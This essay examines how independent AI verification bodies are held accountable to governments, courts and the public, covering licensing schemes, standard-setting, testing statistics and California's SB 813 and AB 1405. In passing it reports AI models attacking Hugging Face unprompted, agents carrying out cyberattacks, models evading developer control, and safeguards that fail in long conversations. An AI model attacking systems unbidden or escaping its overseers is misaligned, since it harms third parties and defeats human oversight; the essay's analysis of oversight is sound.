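# How Independent AI Verification Bodies Answer to Elected Government, Courts and the Public

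## What an AI verifier does and whom it might answer to

In independent AI verification, an outside body (the verifier) checks what the company that builds an AI system (the developer) says about the system's safety or behaviour. The conclusion the verifier reports, including its scope and limits, is called a finding. Verifiers include private firms, nonprofit research groups and government institutes. Similar checks have long existed for company accounts, consumer products and food.

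Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the usual case for independent verification bodies. Much of what an outsider would need to know about an advanced AI system is confidential, often for good reason, and takes an expert to interpret. Publishing more documents therefore cannot settle whether a developer's safety claims are true, but an independent auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion for others to rely on. But the auditor is unelected, and people who cannot check the developer cannot easily check the auditor either.

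The difficulty became pressing in 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). California's governor signed two laws on independent assessment the same month, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. By early December the six companies had agreed to hire their auditors before the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Many of the bodies that would license, certify and pay verifiers do not exist yet, according to *Key Institutional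 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

### From a claim to a consequence

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and it claims that the model's safeguards stop the public from using that skill. A verifier tests the safeguards for three weeks and confirms the claim, and the developer releases the model. Two months later, attackers discover that the safeguards fail during very long conversations, and they use the model to shut down a hospital's network.

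A claim such as "our safeguards work" cannot be tested until someone specifies which version of the model, which users and which kinds of misuse it covers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every finding state these things, along with whatever the verifier left out, and that no finding carry over to a new version or a different use. A claim about safeguards is also only half of the usual safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, describes a two-stage process in which a company first assesses what a model can do and then whether its protective measures are adequate. Outside assessors can help at either stage.

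The verifier then needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose four levels of assurance, graded by how much the auditor must take on trust. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, so even a careful finding currently depends on what the developer chose to supply.

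Testing mostly means putting questions or scenarios to the system and analysing the responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions from the results that hold beyond the settings of the test. One reason came up at a February 2026 workshop in Paris, which its organiser describes in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Typical evaluations try a system on a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over conversations of hundreds of turns. The verifier's testing in the hypothetical case had this limitation, and the verifier could have said that three weeks were too short to test long conversations. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result so that verifiers can report such limits and developers gain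 nothing by withholding material.

An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks of the verifier's report, because developers adjust their models and the software around them, and people find new ways to use both. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Finally, others act on the report. A regulator may decide whether to intervene, a court may weigh the finding in a lawsuit, an insurer may use it to set a premium, and a buyer such as the hospital may choose one product over another. Kalkar and colleagues describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts", meaning that the verifier reports what it found and others decide what follows. The principle is sound, but it leaves each party with only a small share of the responsibility. In the hypothetical case, the developer, not the verifier, released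 the finding, perhaps because it was favourable, and the insurer and the hospital relied on it without being able to judge it.

Much then depends on why the finding was wrong, though the possible causes all look alike to the hospital. The verifier may have tested carelessly, or it may have tested well and reported a narrow result that everyone else read too broadly. The developer may have altered the model after the test or withheld a record of earlier failures. Whoever chose the test may have picked one that would be uninformative even if done competently.

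### What it means to be accountable

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but the definition fits a verifier well.

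In the hypothetical case, the verifier is the actor, and the forum could be a regulator, a court or a committee of legislators. The verifier would explain how it tested the safeguards and why it thought the result good enough to report. The forum could then ask why the verifier had not tested long conversations, and judge whether the omission was careless or normal for the field. Consequences might include losing a licence, paying damages or losing clients.

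Scholars have disputed whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition, since a body that has to explain itself in public is already under some pressure. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences, even when nobody imposes any, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish and still gets results. The forum that asks the questions doesn't have to be the one that acts. An audit office exposes waste, for instance, and parliament puts pressure on the minister. The same could happen with a verifier. An academic who breaks the safeguards and publishes the method cannot suspend anybody, but a licensing agency could act on the paper.

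Transparency is not enough for accountability, because a verifier can post its reports online without anyone having a duty to examine them. Consulting the public about a test beforehand is participation, which comes too early to judge what the verifier did. Control is broader than accountability, because it includes cases where a minister orders a verifier to reach a certain result without asking it to explain anything.

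Bovens sorts forums into at least five kinds, each with a plausible counterpart for AI verifiers. Political forums are legislatures, ministers and, ultimately, voters. Legal forums are courts. Administrative forums include inspectors and audit offices, and would include an agency that licenses verifiers. Professional forums are bodies of peers, which hardly exist yet for AI evaluators. Social forums are interest groups and the public, though Bovens doubts that these always qualify, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. A body facing several forums has what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, because each forum applies its own criteria. The forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, as with the hospital, where too many people contributed to the outcome for an outsider to tell who should answer for it.

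Before the release, the developer could have questioned the verifier's findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, which is fair to them. But a developer has every reason to challenge a finding that is too harsh and very little reason to challenge one that is too generous. The mistake in the hypothetical case favoured the developer, so the only party certain to read the draft was also the least likely to object. A licensing agency might have caught the mistake if somebody had given it the job. Kalkar and colleagues propose that verifiers record a plan before testing starts. An oversight body could inspect that plan, and a sceptical official might have noticed that it contained no long conversations. Without such a body, a regulator or a rival verifier would have needed both access to the details and some standing to raise the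 matter.

More people can act afterwards. An agency that licensed the verifier could review its work and suspend it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that unsupported conclusions trigger a fresh analysis at the verifier's expense, and that serious or repeated failures halt new assignments. The hospital could sue the developer, and the finding would probably come up in court. Whether the hospital could also sue the verifier depends on local law. Legislators could call a hearing, and insurers and buyers could stop trusting the verifier's reports. None of this directly helps the hospital's patients, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. It has a preventive effect because a verifier that expects to defend its methods to a hostile questioner has a reason to test more thoroughly.

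Under Bovens's definition, the developer is itself a forum in current practice, and sometimes the best equipped one. It can ask the verifier to justify a result, dispute that result, and decline to hire the verifier again. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) points out that the companies can limit the access of the evaluation firms that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted, and can stop using them. A verifier in that position is accountable in every respect Bovens lists, but to the company it checks.

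### Kinds of verifier and their first forum

Proposals differ over what sort of body should check AI systems, but five kinds recur. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) surveys proposals ranging from audits of particular uses of AI to a government body that would approve systems before release.

A private verifier that a government has licensed under a statute is usually called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. In the model that Fathom promotes, government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses expert bodies to verify that products meet them. Developers who take part may gain legal certainty, some protection from lawsuits, or insurance. An IVO answers first to the public body that granted its licence and can revoke it.

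A registered auditor has joined an official list and accepted its conduct rules. Registration does not necessarily mean that anyone has checked the auditor's skill. In daily work, the auditor answers first to the client that hired it and then to the agency that keeps the register, which has whatever powers the law provides.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as independent evaluators who have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and who typically work in its offices. An agreement with the developer usually sets the terms of their work, so they answer first to the developer as a party to that agreement. The agreement may also specify whether serious concerns go next to a senior employee responsible for safety, the board or a government body.

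A government institute is a public office that tests AI models itself. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a small unit of the Commerce Department. Such an institute answers first to the department or minister above it, who answers to the legislature and, eventually, to voters.

No international AI inspectorate exists yet. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president have proposed an institution that could set standards and help with verification, which the Norwegian leader compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In October, about 400 scientists also called for a body to oversee containment standards and incident reports, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).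 An inspectorate modelled on the atomic agency would answer first to its member states and only distantly to individual voters.

### Independence from whom

Accountability is different from independence, which means that no one else controls a verifier's findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding test for independence. Evaluators must be able to exercise their own judgement and publish without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep operating over time. Kenya's AI safety institute shows why these practical conditions matter. In a 2025 joint exercise, its researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of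 Kenya running the models. The Kenyan researchers were credited as co-authors, but it is unclear whether they could have repeated the evaluation on their own. A verifier that could not repeat its tests would be unable to recheck its own finding after the hospital attack.

A verifier has authority if it has the power to give its findings consequences. A statute can grant this power, but so can habit. If no insurer will cover a model without a certain firm's approval, that firm has authority even if no law grants it. Legitimacy, by contrast, means either having good grounds for exercising that power or being accepted as having them. A verifier can have one without the other. In the hypothetical case, the public might have trusted the verifier without good reason until the morning of the attack.

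Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", but more freedom from one tends to mean less freedom from the other. Verifiers need money, access to models and some legal backing. A verifier that gets these from government has less need to please developers, but politicians gain power over its budget, staff and right to publish. A verifier that keeps its distance from politicians has to get these things elsewhere, most obviously from the industry. Charitable funding helps with money but not with access.

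CAISI's year shows how politics can affect a government verifier. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials had told the unit to halt its public assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. OpenAI, whose models the unit tests, had been arguing that the unit should keep its power. In October, the administration planned to have senior CAISI officials report to the White House, where an official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told AP that findings could be altered or muted to suit the tech industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president might raise the unit's profile and perhaps bring it more money.

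Both camps are being reasonable. Elected officials are supposed to direct government offices, and a testing unit that no president or minister could touch would be hard to reconcile with democratic control. Officials can hold a verifier accountable by asking it to defend its methods or by removing it for bad work. The worry is that they could also control the result by rewriting or burying a finding, which would leave other forums with nothing to question. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

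Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Elected government would then control the general rules but stay out of individual findings. This seems right in principle, but it depends heavily on the rules being good. If the approved standard had called only for short conversations, the verifier in the hypothetical case could have fully satisfied its overseers and still been wrong about the hospital.

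## Who decides what counts as safe enough

Much therefore depends on who writes the two layers of the standard that a verifier applies. An outcome standard is the result that a legislature or agency requires, such as an acceptable level of risk. A technical criterion is the test, metric and pass mark that a verifier uses to decide whether a system achieves that result. For example, the outcome standard might be that the public must not be able to use the model to break into computer networks, and the technical criterion might be no successful break-ins in 300 attempts.

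In the United States, developers mostly write their own safety standards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering the largest developers, requires each company to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and then holds the company to its own commitments, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). President Trump's September accord with the companies is voluntary, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That same month, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

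The request is understandable but hard to carry out, because a government cannot order developers to pass a test that nobody knows how to design. OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules relies on evaluation methods that do not exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose dividing the job between elected governments and private specialists. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate. They start from two problems, and the usual remedy for one worsens the other.

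The first problem is called the technical deficit. Legislatures and agencies regulate by writing text, and they struggle to turn legal demands into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Machine-learning systems are also harder to predict than a car engine, whose parts were all designed by people, because they derive their own rules from data and customers use them in ways their designers never considered. The EU's AI Act and the voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, call for developers to identify, assess and reduce risks, but neither defines an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a business chooses its own objectives, such as fairness, and documents its work against them.

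The second problem, the democratic deficit, arises when governments ask industry to fill in the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark accept private standards where everyone wants the same thing. The Franklin Institute, a private body, produced boiler safety standards in 1836 after a series of deadly steamboat boiler explosions, and the goal of preventing more was not in dispute. AI standards often involve real disagreement. One ISO report on bias offers a set of statistical measures, but judges, juries and regulators decide what counts as discrimination by weighing evidence against legislation and past cases, and unlike a committee of engineers, they ultimately answer to the public. Hadfield and Clark doubt that more open committees would solve this, because they think private bodies should not settle such questions at all.

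Under this scheme, government sets the outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators devise methods for achieving those outcomes. Each needs a government licence, which it keeps only while its methods work. Developers must hire a licensed regulator but can choose among several and switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they provide, because the licence fixes that. They would have more power than the verifiers described so far, since they could impose requirements and collect fines as well as report findings.

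Hadfield and Clark expect this to fix both deficits. Private regulators with customers required to use them would attract investment and engineers to build testing tools, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is bad at developing. Officials who answer to voters would still make the contested choices, and they would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

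The argument works best when people can count the outcome. Police forces record car crashes, so an official can check whether cars under one regulator crash more than cars under another. Nobody has a comparable count of attacks that a model's safeguards prevented. Without one, the official cannot tell a good regulator from a cheap one, and regulators will end up competing by lowering their quality. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical experts of their own and the will to revoke licences.

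Their example on biological weapons shows the difficulty. Government would begin with the principle that a licensed tester's work should justify "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to the best available attempts to extract help with certain toxins. A group of experts would then judge what "high confidence" and "not vulnerable" mean, and revise its view as the field learned more. The experts would therefore decide how much risk the government's principle permits. That may be the best available arrangement, but it moves part of the political choice to a body that voters did not elect, which is also Hadfield and Clark's objection to standards committees. The difference is that a government appoints the experts and can replace them.

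Choosing a method can involve values too. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge individual cases. One country licenses all seven, another rejects the panels, and a third rejects the data audits. Hadfield and Clark present this as a strength, since countries can share regulators without agreeing on everything. But an official who accepts a data audit has accepted that fairness depends largely on who appears in the data, and someone the system misidentifies may disagree.

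### What 300 clean tests prove

Testing a model's safeguards looks like a more purely technical job than judging fairness. Suppose a verifier tries to break the safeguards *n* times, and they hold every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The verifier cannot conclude that *p* is zero. It can ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became too unlikely to believe, and by convention "too unlikely" usually means less than a 5% chance:

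(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. After 300 clean tests, the verifier can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is probably below 0.1%.

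If people use a model a million times a day, a failure rate below 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures daily, even though the rate sounds safe.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day the bound allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These numbers are upper limits. The true number could be zero in every row, but the verifier has not done enough testing to know. More tests cost money and delay the release, so whoever picks the row is deciding how much risk other people should bear to save the developer time. Statistics can quantify this trade-off but cannot determine which row to pick.

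The confidence level and the pass mark involve similar choices. After 300 tests without a failure, a verifier can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but with 99% confidence only that it is below about 1.5%. If the pass mark allows one failure, the verifier needs about 475 tests instead of 300 to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

The definition of a failure matters at least as much. A thousand useless fragments of attack code may do less damage than one complete break-in at a hospital. But a verifier that counts only complete break-ins may find no failures in a model that regularly gives attackers most of what they need. Someone has to decide whether partial help counts, and a hospital and a software company could reasonably disagree.

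China's standards authorities have already turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into tests with pass marks, which Hadfield and Clark describe. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. A model that faced exactly 500 questions of the first kind could answer 25 of them and still pass. Meeting one mark makes it harder to meet the other, because safeguards strict enough to turn away every attacker will also turn away some of the hospital's own security staff, who ask similar questions when they test their defences. The underlying rules require services to adhere to "core socialist values", so an exact pass mark can serve a goal that many people would reject.

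Other parts of the calculation are technical. The formula assumes independent tests, and 300 rewordings of the same request are not 300 independent tests. It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so a verifier learns very little about long conversations by testing short ones. Attackers are not a random sample of users. Once one finds a working method, others can copy it, and the failure rate measured in the test no longer applies. A competent verifier can deal with some of these problems and disclose the rest without a mandate from voters.

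Value judgments can therefore be only partly separated from measurement. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers define the risks and uses that call for independent checks, and standards bodies define what verifiers test against. Verifiers would not decide which risks deserve government action. They also suggest separating the criteria that verifiers can already measure reliably from those they cannot, and phasing in legal duties as methods improve. This division is sensible, but if lawmakers name a risk without saying how much of it they will accept, the standards body has to choose, because a test needs a pass mark. Lawmakers could make that choice themselves without picking *n*. They could set a tolerable number of serious failures and require verifiers to report how many their tests cannot rule out, in terms like those in the table's last column.

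### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The most prominent attempt to put a number on unacceptable harm came from a developer, Anthropic. In October 2026, Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let officials stop a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that more than 50 people would be killed or seriously hurt, or that damage would exceed $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt the model.

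Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) listed harms the threshold leaves out, including a model that seems likely to kill only a few people and any amount of AI-powered fraud. The hospital attack would be a borderline case, because one hospital's patients might not reach the threshold, but officials could argue that attackers able to shut down one hospital could shut down twenty. California's SB 53, whose threshold is almost the same, counts only harm from a single incident, so under such a rule a thousand small failures a day would never add up to a catastrophe.

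Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics that the draft had taken the figure from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American bills generally set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

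Kalkar and colleagues object to centring verification on catastrophe, which they argue puts an agenda that developers defined ahead of known harms that happen more often but fall well short of the threshold. Developers' priorities then shape the questions, the methods, the access and even what counts as credible evidence, so a verifier can be formally independent and still work largely on developers' terms. They add that people outside the companies under examination also need the results. A school choosing an AI tutor wants to know how the tutor affects its pupils, and learns little from a finding that the underlying model cannot help to build a weapon. Illinois's new audit law and two federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks, while Connecticut's pilot scheme uses risk and harm standards that the state sets. A bill in Ohio would let the verifier choose which risks to assess, which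 is hard to reconcile with lawmakers making that decision.

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed concentrating on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, because the damage would be severe and hard to reverse, and AI could plausibly enable it soon. If a chatbot gives somebody bad financial advice, a court can award compensation and the regulator can tighten the rules, but these remedies could not undo an engineered pandemic. Cimino also stressed that the draft's threshold would not remove companies' liability for smaller harms.

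There is also a democratic argument for focusing on catastrophic risk. People who disagree about what makes hiring fair nearly all agree that nobody should release a pathogen, so a law about pathogens, like the rules on boilers, leaves fewer contested choices to experts. Such a law is also easier to pass. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, told reporters that he hoped both parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move*.

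A high bar also limits political abuse. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA noted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER AI Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. But he acknowledged that reducing the government's emergency powers might make sense to people who do not trust the executive branch with them.

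However, the threshold would be hard to meet in practice. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, no incident that the leading labs had disclosed by early November had caused harm on that scale. Officials would therefore have to persuade a judge that something unprecedented was imminent. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, reproduced Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and tested the threshold against a July incident. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, without being told to. Mowshowitz thought any reasonable person would want such an event reported, but it came nowhere near $1 billion or 50 deaths.

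Much of this dispute conflates two decisions that need different thresholds. Halting a model is drastic, so a high threshold is defensible. Examining a model or reporting an incident is far less drastic, and waiting for a billion-dollar risk before doing either would leave officials with little evidence when they went to court. Cimino pointed out that the draft does require reports when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which is a step toward a lower threshold for reporting.

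Kalkar and colleagues are right that the focus suits developers, but "developer-defined" is too strong. California's elected legislature adopted the threshold, which Mowshowitz describes as a compromise between industry, which wanted it higher, and people worried about AI, who wanted it lower. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI and some of them are developing tests of AI in everyday use. Their point about schools and employers still holds, because nobody who negotiated the threshold was there to ask what a school needs to know.

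### Who gets a say

Much of the bargaining is private. Anthropic showed its draft to a small number of congressional offices, and the public learned of it through a leak. Semafor reported that AI labs and advocacy groups were commenting on another safety bill while three senators were still working on it and before the text was public. Lobbying is also expensive. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

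Rulemaking is more open, because an American agency must normally publish a proposal and consider comments from anybody who sends them before it issues a binding rule. According to Bullock's comments in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the FRONTIER AI Act would give the government strong powers to write such rules, while Anthropic's draft would give it almost none. Leaving out those powers protects developers from a hostile president, but it also removes the public comment stage, where a hospital association, for example, could have complained that a proposed test covered only short conversations. Anthropic's June framework did include a yearly review of the criteria for deciding which developers the rules cover, with input from academics, civil society and industry.

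Europe relies more on standards bodies. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and the European Commission has asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical details. Their work becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission accepts it and cites it in the EU's official journal. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which gives companies an obvious reason to aim for the thresholds it sets.

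National standards bodies send the delegations and cast the votes. The EU helps fund a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests, but they do not have a national delegation's vote. Hadfield and Clark report that engineers from the companies that will adopt the standards make up most of the technical committees at ISO, the international standards body. Charities and small firms can join but can rarely pay someone to attend full-time. A similar imbalance has long existed in American accounting, where industry groups have supplied an average of 60 to 65% of the responses to the standard-setter's consultations.

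Until recently, outsiders often had to pay to read AI standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the 14 that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that barred them from sharing copies. In Europe, two nonprofit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the European Commission's refusal to give them copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour in March 2024, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for refusing. Hadfield and Clark read the judgment to mean that standards EU law cites as a way to show compliance must be free to the public, and they expect this to apply to the AI Act.

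The ruling helps people who want to criticise a standard after the committee has finished it. A patients' group could discover that a test used only short conversations and tell a newspaper or a member of the European Parliament. To change the test beforehand, the group would need someone with the technical knowledge and time to sit through the drafting, which can take years. A hospital might manage that through a trade association, but its patients almost certainly could not.

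People affected by a system might contribute more easily to its testing. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people who know the setting and the communities affected. They cite a proposal by their co-author Gabriella Waters for disabled people and accessibility experts to join the teams that try to make a system fail, and for trials in homes and workplaces. These testers can notice failures that engineers would not have thought to look for, even if they don't understand confidence bounds. But if the verifier can only report against a fixed list of criteria, it may have nowhere to record what they find.

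Many people may be happy to leave all this to specialists. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, 56% of Americans said they would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. The result deserves some weight despite its source, but it does not show how much the experts should decide. Someone can reasonably let a statistician choose the number of tests and still want a vote on how many failures a day are acceptable.

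## How governments license, supervise and remove verifiers

Under a licensing scheme, a government can decide who runs tests even if it cannot design every test itself. Officials set the entry conditions for verifiers, supervise their work and remove the ones that fail.

In the United States, California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for a broader group of AI auditors. Neither scheme has opened yet, so they can be judged only on what the laws require and leave out.

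### How SB 813 changed hands

California's legislators twice changed who would designate IVOs under SB 813, according to the bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the earliest version, from 2025, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons at an acceptable level. The Attorney General would have written the minimum requirements for those plans and the rules on conflicts of interest. Designated bodies could have certified AI models and withdrawn those certificates.

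Californians elect their Attorney General separately from the governor, so voters angry about a bad designation would have known which official to blame. The drawback is that the Attorney General also sues AI companies. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If Bonta had also licensed the verifier that approved those agents, OpenAI could have used the verifier's finding in its defence, and Bonta would have had to dispute the finding of a verifier he had licensed.

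By January 2026, the bill had moved the power to designate verifiers to a proposed California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) would have set up. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The commission would also have advised state agencies, charged fees and written regulations. A later draft placed it under a different agency, with a deadline of July 2027. A commission makes it harder for one politician to give a friend a licence, and California generally requires such bodies to deliberate in public. But voters cannot remove commissioners directly, and shared decisions make it harder to tell who was responsible for a mistake.

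Legislators dropped the commission before the final votes and gave its job to GovOps. The Senate approved the last amendments by 37 votes to none. GovOps also oversees the state's Department of Technology, and the governor appointed its secretary, Nick Maduros. The line of accountability is therefore short, since the verifier answers to the agency, the agency to the governor, and the governor to voters. Its weakness is that it depends on the governor, who can press the agency to move faster or let the scheme weaken through neglect.

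The earlier Attorney General's version would have required a verifier to justify its status again every three years. The enacted law sets no expiry date, so unless GovOps adds one to its own criteria, a verifier keeps its status until an official removes it.

### Getting in

AB 1405 requires little of auditors who apply to register. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by giving GovOps its contact details, the state laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The auditor must state the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, but the law does not require officials to judge whether that basis is sound. GovOps must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

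From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments made under an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted definition does not. The verifier in the hypothetical case might therefore not have needed to register, depending on whether the developer needed the safeguards to comply with a state law such as SB 53.

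Designation as an IVO is harder to get. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to show their qualifications, disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and supply the documents GovOps needs to check the application. GovOps must then consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the company it assesses. The law does not specify how much expertise is enough, so officials will decide.

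The law also does not limit a designation to a particular kind of work. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it should, so that a verifier approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not go on to assess cyber capabilities. Without that limit, the verifier in the hypothetical case could have earned its designation by auditing hiring software and then used the same designation to test a hacking model.

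GovOps must convene working groups to help write the criteria and report their findings to the Legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, presumably so that no single company dominates. Consumer groups and trade unions have no guaranteed place, and GovOps must consult them only "as appropriate". Developers are therefore guaranteed a role in drafting the rules for the people who will check them.

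### Conflicts of interest

AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from doing a covered audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The auditor cannot evaluate a system that it helped to design or run. It also cannot assign anyone to the audit who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

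Earlier drafts of the law barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version lets testers seek a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. This matters because evaluators and developers already know each other well. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and a shared outlook on which risks matter.

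AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards. If GovOps decides that an accounting firm has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. This spares firms a second set of rules, but a board created to regulate accounting may have to judge whether a firm tested an AI system properly.

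Under SB 813, an IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to stop selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law has barred financial auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients since 2002. They would also exclude anyone from an evaluation who holds shares in the company or has a close relative who does. AB 1405's general test of independence might cover some of these cases, but GovOps would have to argue each one.

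### Watching the work

Neither California law requires GovOps to inspect a verifier's tests. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate after someone reports a violation. Any individual can file a report through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could review them.

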